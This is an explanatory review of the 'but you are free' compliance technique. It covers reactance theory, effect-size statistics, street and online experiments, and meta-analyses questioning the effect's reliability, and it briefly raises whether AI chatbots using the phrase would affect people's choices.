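# "But you are free" phrasing, psychological reactance and persuasion by AI

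## The phrase, the theory behind it and how effects are measured

In the "but you are free" (BYAF) technique, a person makes a request and adds that the other person may say no. Two French psychologists, Guéguen and Pascual, named and first tested the technique in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (2000). Their assistants stopped people in a shopping mall and asked, "Sorry Madam/Sir, would you have some coins to take the bus, please?" For half of the people, they added, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Of those who heard the added sentence, 47.5 per cent agreed, compared with 10 per cent of those who did not.

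This is surprising, because the extra sentence contains no reason to give, offers nothing in return, and draws attention to the option the requester hopes the stranger will not take. Yet many researchers have since reported the same effect with other requests and with equivalent sentences such as "do not feel obliged". *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments, though how far to trust them is disputed. The usual explanation of the effect comes from an older theory in social psychology, the theory of psychological reactance.

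### Reactance in four steps

Jack Brehm, an American psychologist, published the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. Reactance is people's motivation to restore a freedom they believe is threatened or lost. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter, describes a sequence of four components: a freedom, a threat to it or its loss, the arousal of reactance, and restoration of the freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) treats the same components as a causal chain, in which a threat makes people harder to persuade only by arousing reactance.

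These freedoms are particular things a person could do or believe, rather than liberty in general. The person must know of the freedom and feel able to exercise it. Someone who never knew that a museum opened on Sundays feels no reactance when it stops doing so.

Brehm distinguished eliminating a freedom, as an outright ban does, from threatening it, which makes the behaviour harder or more awkward but still possible. Attempts at social influence are threats, so the theory matters to people who study persuasion. Even a favour can be a threat if the recipient feels pressed to return it. A persuasive message may threaten more than one freedom at once. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, people may feel they are losing the freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, or to take no position. A person can therefore react against an argument for something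 they already believe.

The strength of reactance depends partly on how severe the threat is and partly on how obvious it is that the other party intends to persuade. Even slight cues can make people feel more threatened. In experiments with Swiss environmental advertisements, Bünzli and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by a model photographed from below, who loomed over the viewer, than by the same model at eye level. Brehm also expected more reactance when a threat covers a larger share of a person's freedoms, or when the threatened freedom is the only one that meets some need. Researchers have tested those two predictions much less, and the few tests of the first have produced conflicting results.

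Restoration is the step that an observer can see. The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden or discouraged thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, though such a rise can have other causes, so the example illustrates the idea more than it proves it. A student who could no longer get a drink might recover some of the lost freedom indirectly, by watching friends drink or encouraging them. People also become hostile to the source of the threat or disparage its competence and motives, and the threatened option itself often becomes more attractive. If none of this works and restoration seems impossible, the motivation fades into something like helplessness.

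Brehm thought that nobody could measure the state directly. Researchers now usually do so by asking about anger and critical thoughts.

### From the theory to the phrase

Communication researchers turned the theory into advice about wording. They call language controlling when it presses for one response, with words like "must", "ought" and "should", and they compare it with gentler versions that use "perhaps" or "maybe". Autonomy-supportive language goes further by acknowledging that the decision belongs to the listener. The BYAF phrase is one form of it. Another is the restoration postscript, a sentence at the end of a persuasive message that tells readers the choice is theirs. Some comparisons vary more than how controlling the language is. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a pair of anti-drug slogans, "It's your health, your body, your brain" and "Only complete idiots would do drugs", in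 which the second is insulting as well as controlling.

*You will probably refuse, but…* (Guéguen, 2016) gives most of the argument for how the phrase could work by reducing reactance. A passer-by is free to keep their coins and walk on. A stranger's request threatens that freedom slightly, and more so if the passer-by is in a hurry or has had several such requests that week. The threat arouses some reactance, and refusing is the quickest way to relieve it because it exercises the threatened freedom. Some people therefore refuse even though they had no great objection to giving. If the requester says that they may refuse, the threat shrinks, they have less need to prove their freedom by refusing, and more of them agree.

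There is some evidence for the first link. In *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations*, Carpenter and Pascual (2016) report an American online survey of 131 people, which found that people perceived less threat to their freedom when a request included the phrase than when it was plain or polite. Carpenter and Pascual measured actual agreement in a separate field study, so the survey cannot show that the lower threat made anyone agree.

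The derivation also limits how large the effect can be, because the phrase can win over only people who refused out of reactance. It can't persuade someone who has no change or never gives money to strangers. For reactance to explain the whole rise in the bus-fare experiment, about four in ten of the people who turned down the plain request must have done so to protect their freedom. That seems high for a polite request for a small sum. It is also hard to reconcile with a caution from Rosenberg and colleagues that restoration postscripts can fail or even backfire when the message before them is already gentle. According to the theory, the phrase should help more after a pushy request than after a mild one.

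Guéguen and Pascual, who invented the technique, did not start from the reactance explanation either. In 2000 they mentioned Brehm only for the point that a loss of freedom lowers agreement. They offered four guesses of their own, which they called premature. Feeling free might commit people more strongly to the act, as commitment theory holds. The phrase might also make listeners feel more responsible for the person asking, see the decision as their own, or feel guilty about refusing. The guess about guilt is almost the opposite of the reactance account, because the phrase would raise agreement by making it harder to say "no".

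Another difficulty is that reactance can be used to explain the effects of seemingly opposite phrases. In a 2016 paper, Guéguen tested a sentence that seems to do the reverse of the BYAF phrase, telling people "You will probably refuse, but…" before asking for a donation. He reported that this also raised agreement, and he again explained the effect by reactance. In his explanation, predicting a refusal threatens people's freedom to say yes, and they give in order to restore it. This is compatible with the explanation for BYAF because the two concern different freedoms. But a theorist who can choose after the event which freedom was threatened can explain nearly any result, and Guéguen himself allowed that people might simply have wanted to make a better impression than the requester expected. Counting how many people agreed can't show whether reactance was the cause. Researchers also have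 to measure how much threat people perceive and show that agreement changes with it.

### Compliance, persuasion and feeling free to refuse

Studies of freedom wording measure at least three different outcomes, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The assistants in the bus-fare experiment measured compliance by noting whether people agreed and how much they gave. A Macmillan textbook describes persuasion as an intentional attempt to change attitudes and beliefs, which may or may not change behaviour. In what follows, persuasion means the change itself, in what someone believes, values or intends. Compliance and persuasion can occur separately. A passer-by can hand over a coin without thinking any better of people who ask for bus fare, and a smoker can come to believe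 everything in a health leaflet but keep smoking.

The third outcome is how free a person felt to say no. Someone who agrees gladly looks the same from the outside as someone who gives in, but "not all compliance is equal", as Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) write in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*. They measured the difference by asking people to rate, on seven-point scales, how easy it was to say no, how comfortable they felt doing so and how free they felt to do it. People who had agreed rated how they would have felt saying no.

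Results on one of these outcomes are poor evidence about another. Schlund and colleagues note that, in earlier research, telling people they were free to refuse tended to raise compliance, while stressing their right to refuse did little to make them feel freer. Their explanation is that such assurances address formal penalties, but people avoid refusing because they fear being rude.

Felt freedom to refuse is also different from perceived threat in reactance research, though the terms are easy to confuse. Bünzli and colleagues measured perceived threat by asking viewers whether an advertisement had tried to make a decision for them or to manipulate them. Those are judgements about the message, and someone who sees no such threat in a request may still be too embarrassed to refuse it. So even if the phrase lowers perceived threat, as the reactance account requires, it may not reduce the embarrassment.

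### How researchers express the size of an effect

Researchers report the effect of the phrase in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. Suppose 30 out of 100 people agree to a request without the phrase, and 40 out of another 100 agree to the same request with it. The figures below all describe this invented result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if the phrase did nothing |
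|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in agreement | 40% − 30% | 10 points | 0 |
| Risk ratio | 0.40 ÷ 0.30 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) | 1.56 | 1 |
| φ (phi) | (40 × 70 − 60 × 30) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 70 × 130) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Standardised difference (d or g) | ln(1.56) × √3 ÷ π | 0.24 | 0 |

The difference in agreement is the easiest measure to picture, because it means that ten more people in every hundred said yes. The risk ratio divides the proportion who agreed after hearing the phrase by the proportion who agreed without it. In this case, people who heard the phrase were a third more likely to agree.

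Odds are the number of people who agreed divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that people often misread an odds ratio as a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect, especially when more than about a fifth of people do what is being measured. Here, misreading the odds ratio of 1.56 in this way would suggest that people were 56 per cent more likely to agree, when the true figure is 33 per cent.

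φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, as Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, defines it. In this case the variables are whether a person heard the phrase and whether they agreed. Some papers print it as r. A φ of 0.10 looks like next to nothing, yet it is the same ten people in a hundred.

The standardised difference is used for outcomes that people score on a scale, such as how free they feel. It is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Fillon and colleagues use a version called Hedges' g, which combines the spread from both groups and includes a small correction for sample size. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Yes-or-no answers have no such scale, so analysts convert their results to a standardised difference. The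 formula in the table comes from *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, a guide to the statistics package effectsize. These conversions are approximate, and starting from φ instead of the odds ratio gives about 0.21 for the same 200 people.

The standardised difference also depends on the starting rate. If agreement had gone from 10 to 20 per cent, the gain would still be ten people in a hundred, but the odds ratio would be 2.25 and the standardised difference about 0.45, close to double the earlier figure. Few people give money to strangers in the street, so a study of such requests can report a large standardised effect when only a modest number of extra people donate.

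Researchers also give a 95 per cent confidence interval, because none of these measures shows how far chance could have produced the result. They calculate this range by a method that captures the true value in 95 studies out of 100. In the invented example, the interval runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points in agreement to a rise of about 23. It includes zero, so an experiment of this size could not distinguish a real ten-point gain from no gain. A researcher would need roughly 360 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point gain, and Guéguen and Pascual had 40 in each.

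Almost all of this research is about one person asking another for something. Chatbots and other AI systems also give advice and make requests, and their developers can have them add a sentence like this each time. Does the phrase work when a machine produces it? If so, do people still have a choice, or do they only feel that they do?

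## Street and campus experiments with and without the phrase

In most tests of the phrase, a research assistant stops a stranger, makes a small request with or without the phrase, and notes whether the stranger agrees. The strangers do not know they are in an experiment, so they are not trying to please a researcher, and the test measures what they do rather than what they say they would do. If the two groups differ only in whether they heard the phrase, then the phrase caused any difference in agreement that is too large to be due to chance.

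### Bus fare in a shopping mall

Guéguen and Pascual used four assistants, two men and two women in their early twenties, neatly dressed in jeans and trainers. On sunny spring days, the assistants approached lone shoppers aged about 30 to 50. To avoid picking people who looked generous, an assistant counted a set number of passers-by and stopped the next one, moving on if that person was a child, a teenager, elderly or in a group. When someone gave money, the assistant noted the sum, handed it back and explained the experiment.

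Each group had 20 men and 20 women. Four people agreed to the plain request, and 19 agreed to the request with the phrase added. φ is (19 × 36 − 4 × 21) ÷ √(40 × 40 × 23 × 57), or 0.41, and the odds ratio is (19 ÷ 21) ÷ (4 ÷ 36), or 8.1. Both are very large for one added sentence. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand experiments, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 56 percentage points for the increase in agreement, and from about 2.4 to 27 for the odds ratio.

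The uncertainty comes largely from the small number of people who agreed to the plain request. Four out of 40 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 23 per cent. If four more shoppers in that group had agreed, the odds ratio would have dropped to 3.6 and φ to 0.29. Guéguen and Pascual also report that the four assistants got similar results, but each got an average of only one "yes" to the plain request, so the pair could hardly have detected a difference between assistants.

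Among those who agreed, people who heard the phrase also gave more, an average of 7.05 francs (about a dollar) compared with 3.25 francs in the plain group. Guéguen and Pascual took this as a sign that the phrase made people more involved in helping. But those who heard it may simply have paid the fare, since their average was close to the price of a bus ticket, 6.80 francs. The comparison is also unreliable because only four people in the plain group gave money, 13 francs in total, and one more large coin would have changed their average a good deal.

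A later experiment repeated the request in almost the same words with 320 people, four times as many, in the hall of a French railway station. It appears in *Operationalizations of the “but you are free” technique with the word liberty* (2015), a paper mainly about whether the word "liberty" on a T-shirt has the same effect as the phrase. The plain request persuaded 20.6 per cent of people, and adding the phrase raised this to 29.4 per cent. The gain of about 9 points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 18 points, entirely below the interval for the mall experiment.

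The paper suggests that travellers with trains to catch paid less attention to the request. That may be true, but they agreed to the plain version at twice the rate of people in the mall, so they were not especially unwilling to help. A more ordinary explanation is that small first experiments often overstate an effect, because striking results are more likely to be published and followed up.

### Cancer donations in four countries

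A much larger test gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Pascual, Salanova and colleagues, in *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?* (2021), had students approach 2,204 people walking alone in Bordeaux, Shanghai, Bizerte in Tunisia and Chișinău in Moldova. The students asked for money for cancer prevention and detection, and counted only those who gave on the spot as agreeing.

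"Chaining" means combining two techniques in the hope that they work better together. One group heard only a request to donate. A second group also heard that many people had already donated, a technique called social proof. A third heard the request followed by "But of course, you are free to accept or refuse", and a fourth heard both additions. The first study took place in France and China, and the second in France, Tunisia and Moldova.

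| Version of the request | Gave money, first study (628 people) | Gave money, second study (1,576 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Many others have given | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| BYAF phrase | 27.6% | 32.5% |
| Both additions | 19.1% | 29.9% |

The phrase raised agreement by about 15 percentage points in the first study and 14 in the second, with odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.1. The second study, with 394 people in each group, narrows the likely gain to between 8 and 20 points. When Pascual and colleagues combined the two studies, the correlation between hearing the phrase and giving was 0.16, compared with 0.41 in the mall. If these figures are sound, the phrase persuades about one more person in every seven asked, which would still matter a great deal to a charity.

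The effect may vary by country. Pascual and colleagues calculated it separately for men and women in each country, and the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 in China and Tunisia and from 0.14 to 0.30 in France and Moldova. Pascual had earlier reported almost no effect in China, and one suggested reason is that people in more collectivist societies care less about deciding for themselves. But when Pascual and colleagues tested whether the techniques' effects differed by country, the result was not statistically significant.

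Combining social proof with the phrase brought no extra gain. In the first study, people who heard both were not reliably more likely to give than people who heard the plain request. In the second, they were more likely to give than those who heard the plain request, but no more likely than those who heard only social proof or only the phrase. Pascual and colleagues think the two techniques work against each other, because social proof puts outside pressure on people who are also being told to follow their own will. Their data do not show that the combination is worse than either technique alone, since the difference in the pooled results could easily be due to chance.

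One simpler explanation is that only a limited number of passers-by were persuadable, and either sentence was enough to convince them. Another is that neither sentence worked through its meaning. In the second study, a remark about other donors and a remark about freedom produced almost exactly the same gain, and both made the request longer and a little more personal. To rule out the second explanation, the students would have needed to test an extra sentence that mentioned neither freedom nor other people. The bus-fare experiment lacked this comparison too.

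In the second study, after telling people about the experiment, the students also asked them why they had given or refused. Three judges sorted the answers into nine kinds of reason for giving and nine for refusing. Among the 1,127 people who refused, 19 per cent said they could not afford it, 15.5 per cent had no change on them and about 11 per cent did not trust that the money would reach those in need. Among the 449 who gave, the most common reasons were cancer in their own life or family (22 per cent) and wanting to support the charity's work (about 20 per cent).

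These reasons were much the same whichever version people had heard, with two exceptions. About 8 per cent of people who refused the plain request said they were in a hurry, compared with 2 to 4 per cent in the other groups. People who had heard about other donors were more likely to say they enjoyed helping. With eighteen kinds of reason to compare, one such difference would likely turn up by chance.

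The answers are only weak evidence against reactance. People who refused mostly talked about money, but none of the nine categories of reasons for refusing covered feeling pressured, and someone who refused out of irritation may well have told a student collecting for cancer that they had no change.

### Other requests and other wordings

Nearly all the early research was French. Guéguen co-wrote much of it, and critics have questioned his data in other papers, so tests by other teams are especially useful. In *Free to Say No* (2019), Farley, Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments on an urban university campus in the United States. They asked people to fill in a survey or to lend a stranger their mobile phone for a call, a request the researchers considered high-stakes. Half also heard "feel free to say no", a version of the phrase that mentions only refusing.

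In both experiments, 45 per cent of people agreed to the plain request, according to Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy. With the extra words, 76 per cent agreed to the survey and 95 per cent agreed to lend the phone. The 50-point gain for the phone is larger than the gain in the mall.

Reactance alone could explain that gain only if about nine in ten of the people who refused the plain request were protecting their freedom and hardly any were worried about the phone. It seems more likely that the words also made the asker appear considerate or honest, or that the askers behaved differently when they said them.

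Meineri, Dupré and colleagues (2016), in *Door-in-the-Face and But-You-Are-Free*, combined the phrase with the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester first asks for something large, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they intended all along. Two experiments, with 120 and 1,292 people, compared a plain request for a charitable donation with each technique alone and with both together. All three led more people to agree than the plain request did. In the larger experiment, people who received the combination also gave more on average than those who received the plain request.

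Pascual and colleagues cite these experiments as another failure of chaining, because the combination did no better than one technique alone. They suggest that turning down a large request leaves people feeling obliged, which is again an external pressure. The two descriptions are compatible, because a combination can work better than a plain request without working better than one of its parts alone.

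Guéguen, Joule and colleagues (2013) describe the widest set of tests in *I'm free but I'll comply with your request*. They report that the phrase made people more likely to give money to a stranger, hand over a cigarette, answer a survey and buy pancakes at their front door. In one experiment, the researchers asked people to keep a diary of their recycling for a month, then checked whether they did. The phrase increased both the number who agreed and the number who followed through.

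The exact words seem to matter little. "Do not feel obliged" and "do as you wish" also raised agreement. In a test with 258 people, 41 per cent gave money after a plain request, 76 per cent after the usual phrase and 77 per cent after being told to do as they wished. The effect therefore probably does not depend on a detail of the original sentence, such as its mention of accepting before refusing.

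Telling people twice that they were free to refuse worked better than telling them once, whether the requester repeated the same phrase or used two different ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that telling them once is enough to persuade everyone who is open to persuasion, since a second reminder would then have no effect. The result fits better with Pascual and colleagues' view that the phrase conflicts with techniques that apply pressure. It would also fit the explanation that a longer, more apologetic request simply sounds nicer.

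### What the askers knew and whom they counted

All these conclusions assume that the groups differed only in the words they heard. That is hard to guarantee in a street experiment, because the person asking has to say the words and so knows which version each stranger is getting. An assistant who expects the phrase to work may smile more or wait a moment longer for an answer. Guéguen and Pascual had their assistants use the same tone for both versions, but people do not fully control their tone. Researchers could reduce the problem by hiring askers who do not know what result to expect, or by having observers rate recordings of the requests with the key sentence removed.

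The askers may also influence who hears which version. In most of the cancer experiments, the first passer-by heard the plain request, the second heard the next version, and so on in a fixed order. In Tunisia the students did the same with pairs of people. This order is not random, and the askers know which version comes next before they choose whom to stop. A student about to use the phrase could let a scowling man go by without meaning to cheat. Stopping someone first and then looking at a shuffled card to see which version to use would prevent this.

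Excluding people who walk away early can also make the phrase look more effective than it is. Pascual and colleagues left out anyone who moved on before the student had finished speaking. Those people had not heard the whole request, which is a reason to exclude them, but the phrase comes at the end and makes the request longer, so people who were going to refuse have more time to leave. Suppose the phrase has no effect and 20 of every 100 people agree to either version. If ten of the others walk off while the student is adding the phrase, the student will record 20 out of 90, or 22 per cent, instead of 20 per cent.

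This bias is probably too small to explain the whole result. For the bias alone to raise agreement from 18.8 per cent to 32.5 per cent in the second study, an additional 42 of every 100 people would have had to leave during the last few words. The longest request, with both additions, should also have lost the most people and so shown the highest agreement, but fewer people agreed to it than to either of the shorter versions. The bias could still account for a few percentage points of the gain. Experimenters can avoid it by counting everyone they stop.

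Some places also had few askers. One student made all 320 requests in the French part of the first cancer study, and one made all 528 in Moldova. Each of them used every version, so a student's charm alone would not create a difference between versions. But if she said the phrase especially well, the result would reflect her delivery more than the phrase itself, however many people she stopped.

The kinds of requests tested limit how far the findings apply. Most were for a little money or a few minutes of help, often for a good cause. In *The Effect of the 'Evoking Freedom' Technique*, Pascual, Guéguen and colleagues (2015) noted that earlier studies had used undemanding requests. They tested a more disturbing one, asking 120 people in the street to hold a transparent box with a live animal inside. Holding the box takes some nerve, but only briefly. None of these experiments asked people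 to take out a loan, change a medical treatment or reconsider a firmly held opinion, decisions on which they would have stronger reasons of their own to say yes or no.

The usual method also measures only whether people comply when asked, so it misses any later regret. In the mall, the assistants returned the money immediately, so nobody lost anything they could regret. The reasons collected in the cancer study and the recycling diaries provide a little more information, but neither shows whether people were glad they had agreed.

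### On signs, by email and on websites

Tests in which the phrase is printed or shown on a screen avoid several weaknesses of the street experiments. Everyone reads the same words, without a speaker's tone of voice to influence them, and a computer can assign people to versions at random and count those who leave. These tests are also closer to what happens when a chatbot writes the phrase.

In a 2014 experiment that Pascual and colleagues describe, researchers used an early written version of the phrase to encourage smokers to put their cigarette ends in an ashtray instead of dropping them. A sign above the ashtray told smokers they were free to use it, that most people used it, or both. The sign with both messages worked better than no sign, but no better than a sign with one of them. The comparison group saw no sign at all, and any sign might have helped by drawing attention to the ashtray,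 so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the words about freedom.

Guéguen, Pascual and two colleagues published a test of the phrase in computer-mediated communication in 2002. Guéguen and colleagues later ran experiments that included requests by post, telephone and computer, and reported higher agreement in each case when the phrase was used. So the effect, if it is real, does not require the two people to be face to face.

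Grassini, Pascual and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of the "evoking freedom" technique on sales*, studied a computer-mediated campaign that a shop selling extreme-sports equipment ran to recruit new customers through existing ones. According to the short notice *Be Sure to Tell People They're Free to Say No to Your Request* (2022), the campaign was nearly twice as successful when the shop told customers explicitly that they were free to take part or not. "Nearly twice" is a risk ratio, so the number of extra customers depends on the starting rate. A rise from 40 to 80 per cent brings in twenty times as many extra customers as a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, though both double the result.

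Fointiat, Bastien and Déléant (2019), in *Binding Technology to Change Social Behavior*, tried the phrase in donation requests on websites and tracked where people looked. People who saw the phrase made more gaze fixations, which are brief pauses of the eye. They may have read the request more carefully, or the unexpected sentence may have puzzled them. Eye movements can help explain how people process a request, but they do not show that anyone gave more.

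Across the wider literature, Fillon and colleagues found that the phrase had a stronger effect face to face than through other channels. One explanation is that a request made in person is harder to ignore, so there is more pressure for the phrase to relieve, whereas people can delete an email without embarrassment. Another is that the phrase has less effect than it seems to, and that the askers' manner and their choice of whom to stop account for part of the difference seen in street experiments. Either way, a sentence on a screen would probably have a smaller effect than the same sentence spoken by a student collecting donations.

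## Pooled analyses and the reliability of the data

The measured effect of the phrase varies widely between experiments. It added about 9 percentage points to agreement in a French railway station, and 50 points when American researchers asked to borrow a stranger's phone. Researchers have estimated the typical effect in two meta-analyses, in 2013 and 2023, which average the results of many experiments and give more weight to the more precise ones. The 2023 analysis produced a larger average than the first, but there are also much stronger reasons to distrust it.

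### Does the phrase double agreement?

Christopher Carpenter, a communication professor at Western Illinois University, published the first pooled analysis in 2013. It covered 42 studies and about 22,000 people, and the average correlation between hearing the phrase and agreeing was about 0.13.

Popular accounts were enthusiastic. VICE's *Get what you want from people* called the technique so effective that "it may obviate the need for most others". PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* cited Carpenter's review as showing that the phrase doubles the chances of a "yes", and the marketing blog Neuromarketing made the same claim in its headline, *Four Words That Double Persuasion*. "Persuasion" is the wrong word, since the studies mostly measured compliance, and whether the phrase doubles compliance depends on how many people would have agreed without it.

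For two groups of equal size, the correlation φ can be worked out from p₁, the proportion who agree to the plain request, and p₂, the proportion who agree when they also hear the phrase. With p̄ as the average of the two:

φ = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))

Setting φ to 0.13 and choosing a value for p₁ gives the value of p₂ that Carpenter's average implies.

| Agree to the plain request | Agree with the phrase | Gain in points | Risk ratio |
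|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.3% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 19.2% | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 31.4% | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 42.5% | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 62.9% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 81.2% | 11.2 | 1.2 |

The phrase exactly doubles agreement only when about 9 per cent of people would have accepted the plain request. Requests for money in the street often start near that level, so the popular claim that the phrase doubles agreement is roughly right for a stranger asking for coins. The claim is badly wrong for a request that half of people already accept, where the phrase would persuade about 13 more people in every hundred, and it cannot be true when more than half already accept.

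Readers could also arrive at "double" by confusing odds with probabilities. A correlation of 0.13 implies an odds ratio of 2.1 at a starting rate of 10 per cent, and still 1.7 at 50 per cent.

An average correlation of 0.13 is ordinary for techniques of this kind. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) pooled 78 comparisons testing whether making a large request first helps, and found an average of 0.126 for saying yes. The average for doing what was asked was 0.052, too small to distinguish from zero. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* reports a higher average of 0.27 for the pique technique, in which the requester asks for something odd, such as 37 cents, to arouse curiosity. The technique worked better in France than elsewhere. Most of the early research on the BYAF phrase was also French, but an average cannot show whether such a difference comes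 from French passers-by or from how French researchers run their experiments.

Taken at face value, Carpenter's figures show a modest effect that would be worth the effort of adding one sentence. They do not show that this technique makes others unnecessary.

### Why the second average looks larger

Fillon and colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis. They recorded their plan in advance, which left them less room to choose methods that gave a result they wanted. They took 74 effect sizes from 52 experiments with 19,528 people. One experiment can supply several effect sizes if, for example, it tests more than one wording. The average effect was g = 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.51.

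This analysis came ten years after Carpenter's and included more experiments but fewer people. Fillon and colleagues must therefore have left out some of his studies or counted their participants differently.

They also checked whether features of the experiments predicted the size of the effect, and only whether the request was made face to face reliably did. Papers published after Carpenter's analysis reported effects similar to those in earlier papers. This is mildly reassuring, because later experiments should have found smaller effects if the early results had been flukes. But if later researchers used the same methods, they would have repeated any errors those methods caused.

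Carpenter's 0.13 is a correlation (r) and 0.44 is a standardised difference (d), so they can't be compared directly. The simplest conversion formula, d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), turns 0.13 into 0.26, which closes about two-fifths of the gap between the two figures.

The choice of formula may account for much of the rest. Analysts can also convert a yes-or-no result through its odds ratio, as in the earlier invented example of 200 people, which gives a larger number when few people agree. By this method, a correlation of 0.13 becomes a standardised difference of 0.29 at a starting rate of 50 per cent, 0.33 at 20 per cent, 0.42 at 10 per cent and 0.54 at 5 per cent. In the second cancer-donation study, where the phrase raised giving from 18.8 to 32.5 per cent, the standardised difference is 0.32 by the first formula and 0.40 through the odds ratio.

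If Fillon and colleagues converted most of their results through odds ratios, and most of the requests were ones that few people accept, the two analyses found almost the same effect. Weighting could also contribute to the difference between their results. Meta-analysts who expect the true effect to vary between experiments usually give small experiments more weight than their sample sizes alone would justify, which raises the average if those experiments report larger effects. In any case, the 0.44 does not show that the evidence for the phrase grew stronger between 2013 and 2023.

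Neither average can be taken as the effect of the phrase in a particular setting. Replicability-Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes this point about nudges, small changes to how choices are presented. A 2022 meta-analysis of nudges combined 447 effect sizes and found an average of 0.43, nearly the same as for the phrase. The studies used different methods on different people, so they cannot all share one true effect, and the average is at best the middle of a wide range. The research-methods blog Data Colada goes further and argues that such averages are meaningless. It also notes that published replies to the nudge analysis put the average perhaps as low as zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and leave failures unpublished.

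An average effect for the BYAF phrase combines requests for bus fare with requests to complete surveys, and spoken requests with emailed ones. A charity planning a street collection would learn more from the cancer-donation experiments than from that average.

### The seven studies at low risk of bias

Fillon and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design alone could have produced the result. These ratings usually cover how researchers assigned people to groups, whether the person recording the outcome knew which version each participant had received, and what happened to people who dropped out. Many street experiments on the phrase are weak on these points.

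Only seven studies were rated low risk. Their average effect was g = 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. Fillon and colleagues describe this as no effect, but "no clear effect" would be more accurate, as the interval is very wide. If 20 per cent of people accept a plain request, the low-risk average, converted through odds ratios, means that about 23 per cent would accept it with the phrase. At the ends of the interval, the phrase would lower acceptance to about 15 per cent or raise it to about 34 per cent.

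An interval this wide can arise because the seven studies were small or because their results conflicted. In either case, their average is not a firm estimate. The results are consistent with the phrase having no effect, and also with Carpenter's figure of 0.26, which lies well inside the interval.

The low-risk result is harder to reconcile with the overall average of 0.44, which lies just outside the interval. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would not often produce such a large difference between the low-risk studies and the rest. The natural explanation is that weaker designs exaggerated the effect, but the low-risk studies may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to quality. If they more often used screens or paper, some of the gap could arise because the phrase works less well outside face-to-face conversation.

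Alexandre Pascual, one of the four authors, invented the technique with Guéguen. His interest in the result might have led readers to discount a favourable conclusion, but the conclusion was unfavourable. The team preregistered the analysis and put its materials online, so others can check the most important decisions, including which studies counted as low risk.

### Signs of missing or exaggerated results

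Fillon and colleagues also looked for signs that favorable results were more likely to be published. The problem is worst with small experiments. If each group has 40 people, as in the shopping mall experiment, and four agree to the plain request, at least 11 in the other group must agree for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. That corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.22, well above Carpenter's average. If the true correlation is 0.13 and only significant results are published, every published result from experiments like this will overstate the effect.

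A study's power is the chance that it will find a significant result if the effect is real. If the true correlation is 0.13, an experiment with 80 people in total has a power of about 21 per cent. Reaching the usual target of 80 per cent takes about 230 people in each group. The railway station experiment, with 160 in each, fell short of this, and the second cancer study, with 394, exceeded it. Fillon and colleagues found that most recent studies were too small to detect an effect of the size Carpenter had reported.

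Their first summary measure, the R-index, compares the share of studies that found significant results with the share expected from their statistical power. The analyst estimates each study's power from its own result and takes the median. If the share of significant results is higher than this median, the analyst subtracts the difference, called inflation, from the median. A field with a median power of 80 per cent in which 80 per cent of studies find significant results scores 80. A field with a median power of 50 per cent in which 90 per cent do so has 40 points of inflation and scores 10.

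The research on the phrase had an R-index of 9.77 per cent. This is not the probability that a given experiment will replicate, and it can arise in different ways. A field whose researchers reported their results honestly would also score 10 if its studies had 10 per cent power and one in ten succeeded. If an effect did not exist and journals published only the significant flukes, the R-index would be about 22. A score under 10 therefore shows that the individual studies are weak evidence, but not whether the effect is real.

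The second measure, the expected discovery rate, comes from a method called z-curve, which uses how far each significant result exceeds the significance threshold. Real effects tested with large samples produce many results far above the threshold, while selecting significant results from weak studies leaves a cluster just above it. From this pattern, z-curve estimates the share of all studies conducted, including unpublished ones, that would have produced significant results.

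For the phrase, the estimate was 6 per cent. If the phrase did nothing, about 5 per cent would come out significant by chance, so 6 per cent is barely better than having no effect to find. A standard formula turns this into an upper limit on the share of significant results that are false alarms:

(1 ÷ 0.06 − 1) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.82

Up to 82 per cent of the significant results could be false, though the true share could be far lower.

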